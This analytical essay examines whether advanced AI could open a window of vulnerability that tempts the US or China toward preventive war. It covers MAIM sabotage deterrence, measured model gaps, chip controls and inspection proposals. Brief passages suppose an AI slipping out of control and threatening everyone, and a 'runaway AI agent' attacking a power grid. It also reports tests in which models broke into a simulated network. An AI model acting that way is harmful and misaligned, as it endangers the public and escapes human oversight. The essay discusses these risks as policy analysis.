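### Larger comparisons

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of economies. In at least eleven and perhaps fifteen of them, the state retrenched, meaning that it reduced its commitments, spent less on its forces or relied more on others. Six of the fifteen later regained their old rank, while none of the states that refused to retrench did so. This is encouraging, but a state can fall in economic rank without fearing for its safety. Several states also appear more than once, so the eighteen cases are not all independent.

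In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson estimated how far states could have expected power to shift, to account for shifts that a war prevented. They found that war was more likely when the expected shift was larger. This supports the link between expected decline and war that Fearon, Copeland and Van Evera all describe, but it does not show whether the leaders who fought had made the same forecast, or whether the rival would have exploited its gains.

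Levy had earlier raised a broader problem with such statistics. The usual figures for soldiers, steel and population record slow changes well but miss sudden ones, such as Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway, which frightened Japan in 1904, or the Czech arms sale to Egypt in 1955, which frightened Israel in 1956.

Michael Beckley (2023) studied rising powers whose growth had slowed. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* he found that over the past 150 years such states usually became more repressive at home and more expansionist abroad, as they looked for new markets and raw materials. If he is right, a state that worries about its future may be one that everyone else still regards as rising, as some scholars say of Germany and Japan before the Second World War. But expansion here includes foreign loans and naval bases as well as conquest, so his findings are better evidence that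 slowing powers become assertive than that they start wars.

### Did the states that fought face worse dangers?

States that stayed at peace would be a poor guide to the risks faced by those that fought if governments fought mainly when the danger was greatest. Suppose that ten declining states have fairly friendly rivals, each with a 10 per cent chance of attacking later, and ten have hostile rivals, each with a 60 per cent chance. Eight of the states with hostile rivals start preventive wars. On average, about 18 per cent of the twelve that stay at peace will later suffer an attack. Judging the eight that fought by that figure would suggest that they had overestimated the danger, although each had faced a risk more than three times as high.

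The American decisions of 1953 and 1963–64 are less open to this objection, because the government seriously considered war both times. German leaders also chose not to fight in the Balkan crises of 1912–13, but they went to war so soon afterwards that nobody could see what a stronger Russia would have done.

| Declining state and rival | What the rival did with its strength | What protected the declining state |
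|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union | Pressed for concessions over Berlin and put missiles in Cuba | Nuclear retaliation |
| United States and China | Little against the United States | Overwhelming military superiority |
| Britain and United States | Won disputes in the Americas, later forced Britain out of Suez | An ocean and shared interests |
| Britain and France, and Germany | Conquered France and bombed Britain | Rearmament and alliances that came too late for France |

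Each protection in the first three rows was weaker or absent for Germany in 1914. Germany shared a long land border with Russia and could not threaten to destroy Russian cities within hours. The American cases therefore cannot show that Germany would have been safe in 1917, but they are evidence that leaders as experienced as Kennedy could badly misjudge how a rival would behave once it was stronger.

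These cases support Van Evera more than Copeland on the consequences of decline, because in three of the four the rising state used its strength to bargain and never attacked. The evidence favours Copeland on the trend, because the Soviet Union and China acquired the weapons the Americans had predicted, and China did so sooner than the CIA expected.

Copeland can also explain why the Americans kept the peace. They were losing their lead in weapons but still had the larger economy, so they had good reason to think that a harder line could slow their decline. Britain fits his theory too, since it was never strong enough on land to fight the United States with confidence. The 1930s are harder for Van Evera to explain. Britain and France had a military advantage over Germany in 1933, and because they did not use it, they later faced the attack that preventive war is supposed to avert.

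## Who says that AI is opening a window of vulnerability, and what exactly do they claim?

Several American researchers and company leaders think the first country to build far more capable AI could gain a lasting lead over its rivals. Some add that a rival might attack to prevent this, or that the United States should use its present lead before it fades. Hardly any recommend starting a war. There is less evidence that China's leaders see a window, and much of it comes from American analysts.

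Most of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or about superintelligence, which would far exceed it.

### Who would be declining?

If a lead in AI grows by itself, because AI helps to build better AI, the leading state gains by waiting and only the state behind it has a reason to hurry. If the lead is about to fade, the leader has a reason to hurry. Someone can believe both that the lead grows by itself and that it is about to fade only by assuming that it will disappear unless the leader first builds AI powerful enough to make it permanent.

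Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, came close to this view in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He thought a temporary American lead might become durable because AI systems could help build smarter systems. He wanted to protect the lead by restricting China's access to chips, and did not propose using force.

Other statements are vaguer. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) cite the White House's AI plan of July 2025, which stressed national leadership, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who urged staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) forecast that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations. That could happen even if the first state to build AGI did not stay ahead.

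Abraham and her colleagues model the race as a game in which two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with fewer precautions. If coming first seems worth more than the added risk, both tend to speed up, even when both would do better slowing down together. The value of coming first is an assumption, so the model shows how governments would behave if they believed in a first-mover advantage, whether or not they were right.

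RAND, an American research organisation, found a similar link between belief and behaviour in exercises about a sudden advance in AI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, has discussed force more openly. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank, he recommends an exercise in which American officials would work out when and how they might halt a Chinese AGI project. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that the options include attacks on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI.

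Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. This weakens the case for attacking, because if that process is slow or sometimes fails, the United States would have time to respond after China built AGI. Stokes suggests preparing to copy or steal the technology.

The Chinese news site Guancha objected that the proposal used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure and would push technological competition towards war. China's premier, Li Qiang, had warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, a much milder concern than fear of conquest.

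American analysts mostly doubt that Chinese leaders see a window closing. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley. The RAND researcher Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, his colleague Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them. If he is right, attacking American AI projects would harm China's own plans.

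### When would a state attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI could lead to preventive war. They consider what would follow politically if progress towards AGI continued rapidly, without trying to predict the technology. The variables below come from another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*.

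| Variable | What would make an attack more likely |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Leaders expect it to be large, fast and lasting |
| How well an attack would work | The rival's progress depends on a few vulnerable data centres |
| What an attack would cost | Leaders think they can avoid a general war |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | Leaders expect the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger |

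The study says the risk is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also think change will be rapid and the first state to get it will stay ahead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds that the danger would rise if AI could quickly improve itself, and fall if AI spread slowly through economies and armed forces, because states that were behind would have time to catch up.

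These variables resemble Levy's four expectations about decline, and they interact. Suppose leaders fear a general war as much as a future in which their rival gains a decisive advantage and uses it against them. Suppose they also think an attack has a 20 per cent chance of starting a general war.

| What the leaders believe | Chance of disaster if they wait | Chance of disaster if they attack |
|---|---|---|
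| A 10% chance that the rival's AI will be decisive, and a 70% chance that an attack would stop it | 10% | 22% |
| A 60% chance that it will be decisive, and a 70% chance that an attack would stop it | 60% | 34% |
| A 60% chance that it will be decisive, and a 10% chance that an attack would stop it | 60% | 63% |

The 34 per cent in the second row is the 20 per cent risk of general war plus the 14 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3) that no war follows but the attack fails and the rival's AI proves decisive. Leaders attack only if they believe that the technology is decisive and that they can stop it. The study therefore recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which would make an attack less likely to succeed whatever leaders thought about AGI.

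Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, even though the state with the monopoly would lose only an advantage while its rival may fear for its survival. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might expect an easy victory, whereas a state that was behind would risk war over a technology that might disappoint. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49, which the United States did not fight to keep.

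None of the four variables covers what caused the shift. A government could use them to work out whether an attack would succeed and never ask whether its own policies had made the rival hurry.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, proposed a way to prevent such a race. They argue that a state trying to dominate through superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it succeeded or failed, since it could overpower them if it kept control of the AI, and the AI itself might threaten everyone if it didn't.

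They therefore expect rivals to threaten sabotage, from secretly degrading a model's training to destroying data centres. A state that foresaw this would not try for dominance. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their strategy also includes keeping advanced AI away from terrorists and staying competitive.

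The proposal assumes an enormous shift in power. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that a state with the only superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the view that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If the advantage were smaller or easier to reverse, a superpower would have much less reason to risk a war over it.

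The danger of losing control of AI is a separate reason for sabotage that does not involve a window of vulnerability. A state might want to stop another state's reckless AI project even if it was not declining relative to that state, much as it might want to stop a neighbour from building an unsafe reactor. The same reason would also apply to the state's own projects.

The threats would keep the peace only if states knew what would trigger an attack and how far it would go. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter lists clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities.

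Mazarr thinks the threat is not believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to justify a war, since there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this uncertainty with nuclear deterrence, where the attack that triggers retaliation is unmistakable. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, concludes that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

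Mazarr's most important objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence rested on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, and must do so on uncertain evidence. Intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons in 2002, even though they were looking for a much more familiar technology than AI. A threat of sabotage might still discourage an open bid for dominance, but it could also push the most dangerous projects into hiding, as Israel's strike did with Iraq's nuclear program.

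### Would nuclear weapons still protect the weaker side?

Fearon, who set out the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would shift military power much between nuclear states. In the Perry World House collection, he points out that North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a major power unless it had a strong ally.

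AGI could end this protection only by enabling a first strike that destroyed the enemy's whole nuclear force, or an almost perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy all the submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse realistically. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks, or choose its movements at random. If the attacker's missile defences became very good, the defender could smuggle bombs in.

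Fearon's earlier model implies that even a large economic shift would give little reason for preventive war, because the chance of conquering a nuclear state would hardly change. Fearon concludes that the goal of reaching AGI first does not justify an intensive arms race or attacks on a rival's projects. He worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

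Pimpale takes the opposite view in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* He argues that AI could make large satellite networks cheap enough to track submarines and mobile launchers, improve missile accuracy, and help shoot down any enemy missiles that survived the strike. This would require a great deal of hardware as well as software. Rivals could respond, because the hardware would take time to build and be hard to hide. Fearon's argument seems stronger, at least unless AI also makes military production extremely fast.

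But Fearon's argument applies mainly to a state's most important interests. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A state could therefore lose a valuable position without being open to conquest.

We also cannot infer from his argument what leaders will believe. Mueller thinks leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than what it can actually do. Miles Brundage, who contributed another essay to the collection, warns that a state might strike if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, even if the rival could not.

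### Ambiguity and resilience

Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while governments know something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Governments can count missiles, but progress in AI is hidden in data, code and private computers. When they cannot tell whether a rival's work is defensive, they tend to assume the worst. She compares this with 1945–62, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to repeated crises.

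Kreps argues that faster development could be safer if governments could observe it, for example by tracking computing power and energy use. She also hopes that AGI would help leaders predict how others will react in a crisis. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because competing companies and countries cut corners on safety.

More openness would help if leaders were exaggerating a rival's progress. But it would not solve the commitment problem, and it would strengthen the case for attacking if it showed that a rival really was about to gain a decisive advantage.

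The contributors also disagree about how much time is left. Writing in 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a policy that does not depend on knowing who is right. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than put winning the race above all else or try to slow it. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible.

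Resilience reduces the incentive for preventive attack on both sides, because a rival gains less by attacking an industry that can recover, and the United States has less reason to attack a rival whose new weapons it can withstand. Mueller acknowledges in his earlier essay that such protection is expensive, that a country has to pay for most of it in advance, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Resilience would also achieve little if superintelligence made its owner as powerful as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear.

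Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal promises by states not to attack each other's AI projects and better intelligence about those projects' progress. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one state complete dominance. But he also wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind, and China could interpret that investment as an attempt to get ahead.

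### Which judgements do they defend?

The authors concentrate on different parts of the case for preventive war. Much of what one author takes for granted is what another disputes.

| Author | Judgement argued for | Judgement assumed or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Alternatives: threats of sabotage can stop a bid for dominance | Trend and consequences: they largely assume that a monopoly would be overwhelming |
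| Burdette and Demelash | Result of war: attacks are tempting only if they seem effective and affordable | Trend: they ask what would follow if AGI shifted power |
| Abraham and colleagues | Alternatives: coordination can leave both countries better off | Trend: their model assumes a first-mover advantage |
| Stokes | Consequences: AGI would not automatically bring dominance | Result of war: he leaves this partly to an exercise |
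| Fearon | Consequences: nuclear states would remain very hard to conquer | Trend: he leaves open when AGI will arrive |
| Kreps | Cause: secrecy and ambiguity make rivals assume the worst | Trend: she assumes a date for AGI |
| Mazarr | Trend and alternatives: change will be gradual, and resilience is safer than threats | Consequences: he accepts that falling far behind would be dangerous |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Alternatives: the United States can prepare to withstand a rival's advances | Trend: their strategy is meant to work whatever course AI takes |

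The cause of the rivalry gets the least attention. Kreps and Mazarr both explain how one state's efforts can frighten another, but neither estimates how much China would slow its work if the United States stopped trying to win.

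## What evidence would show that a claimed AI window is genuine?

The best public tests of 2026 put leading Chinese AI models about half a year behind American ones. That estimate could be wrong by several months, and many of the windows it might imply would be about that long. Nobody has good evidence yet that a lead of this size would let one country coerce the other, or that an attack would preserve the lead for long.

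A government that suspects a window can decide beforehand what would change its mind. Each of the five judgements needs its own test.

| Judgement | Evidence for a genuine window | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | Independent testers, using one method, find the gap moving the same way for a year or more | The gap moves back and forth, or its direction depends on the test |
| Consequences | The leader can turn a better model into lasting power before its rival has an equally good one | The rival catches up while the leader is still putting the model to use |
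| Cause | The rival keeps up its pace when the other state eases its pressure | The rival speeds up and slows down in response to the other state's policy |
| Alternatives | Governments have tried inspection, agreements and better defences, or can show that they would come too late | Nobody has seriously tried them |
| Result of war | An attack would delay the rival much longer than retaliation would delay the attacker | Other laboratories in the rival state would catch up within months |

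### How far behind are Chinese models?

Analysts express a lead in months by counting the time between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that did equally well on the same tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests into one score. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

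CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made two later estimates. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put the model about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated another Chinese model about equal to one OpenAI released six months earlier. On cyberattack tests, GLM-5.2 was about equal to an American model four months older.

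The latest official figure is therefore six months, down from eight. That is too little to call a trend, because the two figures are for products from different companies, a few months apart.

Press reports from 2026 disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is narrowing. Business Today (2026) cited Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. But in November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

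A gap of 3 per cent and a gap of six months can both be accurate measures of the same lead. Nearly every good model scores close to 100 per cent on easy tests, so it is hard to tell from those scores which model is better. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the measured gap depends on the choice of test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced school mathematics | 98.6% | 100% |
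| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixing faults in real software (public test) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language (non-public test) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Exploiting software flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% |

A non-public test deserves extra weight because a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 between two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. On CAISI's own non-public software test, GLM-5.2 did much worse than an older version of Opus.

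### How wrong could the estimate be?

Analysts who agree on the scores can still get different estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models appear only every few weeks or months and rarely have identical scores. An analyst who compares a Chinese model with the next American model above it will underestimate the gap, while using the next one below will overestimate it. Fitting a trend line to each country's models avoids this problem, but the result then depends on which line the analyst fits.

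Epoch AI, for example, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on the index. Many of these open models are Chinese. But Epoch also estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, gaining eight points would take almost seven months.

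The scores are also uncertain. In December 2025 Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with a likely range of 149 to 157, and DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 145, with a range of 141 to 147. At 14 points a year, the gap is about six months. If both scores were at the ends of their ranges, it could be from less than two months to about fourteen. Errors that large are unlikely, but an error of four months would not be surprising.

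These comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. If the best American models are four months ahead of the public ones, a measured gap of six months could be a true gap of ten. But Chinese companies may also be holding models back, and outsiders know less about those.

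Counting chips is not enough to show that a window is genuine. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, attributes much recent progress to better algorithms. A government that judged a rival by its data centres could miss such progress and overestimate how long a rival with fewer chips would need to catch up.

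Models with the same overall score can also differ a good deal in use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared the previous versions of these two models and found OpenAI's ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's ahead in software. An average score might therefore be of little use to an army or a spy agency that wants to know how well a model does particular tasks.

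The hardest thing to measure is whether the lead has begun to grow by itself because AI is speeding up AI research. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, unusually close access to study this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the evidence as open to several interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. The published version also omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could help other developers. A foreign intelligence service would normally have much less evidence than METR had.

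### Could a country use its lead in time?

A better model is not yet a better army. Someone has to connect it to weapons, factories or intelligence systems, test it, and train people to rely on it. A simple formula, in months, shows what this does to a lead:

window = (gap + rival's fielding time) − (leader's fielding time + time needed to exploit the lead)

Fielding time is how long a country needs to put a model into regular use after acquiring it. Suppose the gap is 6 months, both countries need 18 months to field a model, and the leader then needs 5 months to gain something lasting from it. The leader finishes after 23 months and the rival catches up after 24, so the window is one month. This is a window of opportunity for the leader and a window of vulnerability for the rival.

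| What changes | Calculation | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (6 + 18) − (18 + 5) | 1 month |
| The true gap is 4 months shorter | (2 + 18) − (18 + 5) | −3 months |
| The true gap is 4 months longer | (10 + 18) − (18 + 5) | 5 months |
| The leader takes 6 months longer to field its model | (6 + 18) − (24 + 5) | −5 months |

A negative result means the rival catches up before the leader has gained anything lasting. Current measurements have too much error for a government to tell whether it has a useful window or none.

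The state that leads in AI may well be slower to field it. Many of the employees who spoke to Mills no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. A government that shared that worry might leave the world's best model unused for months. A less cautious rival could field a weaker model sooner, at greater risk to itself.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that whoever reaches advanced AI first will receive its benefits gradually, reduced by the harm from accidents it causes. A country that arrived later but handled accidents better could eventually overtake the leader. Jackson cites a survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system for governing AI agents (programs that act on their own). This suggests most organisations would struggle to use a more powerful model quickly and safely.

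Cyberattacks are the best candidate for an exception, because software is quick to deploy. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so, and in April the most any model had done was beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. A country a few months behind could therefore lack an ability that the leader already had in full.

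If each side needed one month to field such a model and the leader needed two to exploit it, CAISI's four-month gap in cyber skills would leave a two-month window. But the institute tested the models with their safeguards off and on an undefended network, and a setup error gave them extra access. The results are good evidence that abilities can jump within months, but weaker evidence that one state could use such a jump to cripple another. An exercise against alert defenders who had time to repair the damage would be a better test.

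### Do chip controls create the window?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so these restrictions may have caused part of the gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the newest rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). From 19 November 2026, companies need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, including data centres outside China.

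The effect could be large for some companies. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cited unnamed sources saying that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Moonshot has a reason to complain, but its forecast is specific enough to check.

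Doubling the release interval would not double the gap. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every six months, and each one matches the American models of six months earlier. Its best model is six months behind on release day and twelve months behind just before the next release, or nine on average. If it releases one model a year that still starts six months behind, the average rises to twelve. The national gap would grow less if other Chinese companies released models in between, and more if each new model also started further behind.

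The controls could have the opposite effect later, by giving Chinese firms a guaranteed market for Chinese-made chips. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so to show this effect, researchers would need to find investments in chip-making that Chinese firms began or enlarged because of the controls. If both effects are real, the gap would first widen and then narrow, and American officials who looked only at the second stage would think China was catching up by itself.

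According to Epoch AI's figures, Chinese models stayed between four and fourteen months behind through three years of controls. The controls did not stop them or obviously help them, but the gap might have been smaller without the controls, so the figures do not settle the question.

Chinese firms also learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. American companies have begun to crack down on this. If they also kept their best models private for safety reasons, Chinese firms would have less to learn from, and the gap could widen without any change in chip policy.

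Policies that slow China could also make its leaders more afraid, as the American oil embargo did to Japan's leaders in 1941. China is in a much less desperate position, though, because its firms still have many chips and can do more with each one as algorithms improve. The most useful test would be to ease one control temporarily in return for a Chinese concession and see whether China's behaviour changed. Neither government has tried this, so claims that the rivalry would continue regardless of American policy remain untested.

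### What could governments do without force?

Inspection would help only if inspectors had a useful measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would stop at a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in relying on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

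Auditors could instead check how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job it runs and the job's purpose. In their example, a slowdown would cut the share of computing power spent on making models more capable from 66 per cent to 20 per cent. They think companies could cheat a basic version of the audit, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect such a large change at participating companies.

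Secret projects are a bigger problem, especially if good models need less computing power than experts thought. backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figures were bad news for any international agreement that relies on counting chips. Another user replied that the figures covered most of Anthropic's models, and that the largest may have used more computing power. backslashN's objection is still a good one, because a limit based on today's chips would allow better models every year as algorithms improved.

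Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that ordinary arms control can work. Civilian and military AI are often the same software, so inspectors would have to look into a country's commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example by running it on separate hardware. This would make each side less likely to mistake the other's business software for preparations for war. It would do less about the shift in power, since a government could move a civilian model to military hardware later.

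Sharing information about tests would be a small start. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much AI research their AI does, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk teams. If Chinese companies accepted the same evaluators, the American and Chinese governments would have figures that neither had produced. The figures would help only if the governments were willing to believe them, and in 2003 the American government was not willing to believe the weapons inspectors in Iraq.

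Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Officials could use it to explain that an attack on a power grid came from a runaway AI agent rather than an order. The channel addresses pre-emption because it could calm a government that thought it was already under attack, but it would not reassure one that feared being much weaker in five years.

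*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. When Root adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as losing control of AI, cooperation becomes possible. One sign that cooperation is possible would therefore be that both governments act as if they face those dangers, for instance by slowing their own projects when they consider them unsafe.

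### How much delay would force buy?

Nobody has published a convincing estimate of how long an attack would delay a national AI industry. American agencies thought the strikes of June 2025 delayed Iran's nuclear programme by three to nine months, even though Iran had only a few enrichment plants. Gul (*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, 2026) counts three leading AI companies in the United States but dozens of strong ones in China. If an attack set China's best company back a year and the second-best was two months behind it, the country would lose about two months.

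An attack on many data centres at once would do more damage, but probably less than one would expect from the number of buildings hit. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days. A country that kept that many chips could keep training models like most of those Anthropic released in 2026, if its engineers knew how. It would have fewer chips for experiments and customers, so its progress would still slow.

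The attacker would also have to count its own losses from retaliation. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, its attack sets China back six months, and China's retaliation sets the United States back six months. The lead is still six months. If China were set back only two months and the United States nine, China would be a month ahead. The United States has fewer leading companies, so it may have more to lose from such an exchange.

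Covert sabotage might avoid retaliation, because the victim may not know who was responsible. Karl Mueller notes that this also makes threats of punishment less useful for deterring it. But sabotage small enough to stay secret would probably gain only weeks, and a government would have to keep repeating it.

To justify force, officials would need to write down how long a delay they expect an attack to cause, what they would do with the extra time, and why an agreed pause could not gain as much. If the expected delay were shorter than the margin of error in the measured gap, they could not tell afterwards whether the attack had worked.

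### Signs of a false window

There is reason to doubt a claimed window if the decisive moment is always two years away and each delay leads to the same call for haste. A single revised date proves little, since forecasters should change their minds when they learn something. A more specific forecast, such as that a Chinese model will match Fable 5.2 on a particular non-public test by June 2027, would be much easier to check.

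Another sign is that both sides say they are falling behind. American officials could cite Stanford's report that the gap had closed, while Chinese officials could cite Moonshot's fear of losing its chips. As with France and Prussia before 1870, at least one of them is wrong unless they are worried about different things, such as model quality and chip supply. In that case, each side would need to show that the advantage it was losing was the one that mattered.

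If analysts take a strong Chinese model as proof that China is catching up, and a weak one as proof that China is hiding its best work, no test result could reassure them. American analysts reasoned in much the same way about Iraq's rocket tubes in 2002. It is reasonable to suspect that China is hiding models, since hidden models do exist in the United States, but an analyst who suspects this should be able to say what China would have done differently if it had nothing to hide.

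The source of the estimate also matters. An AI company that wants government contracts or weaker regulation gains if officials believe a rival is close behind, and one that wants chip controls gains if they believe the lead is worth protecting. A Chinese newspaper has reasons to describe the gap as small.
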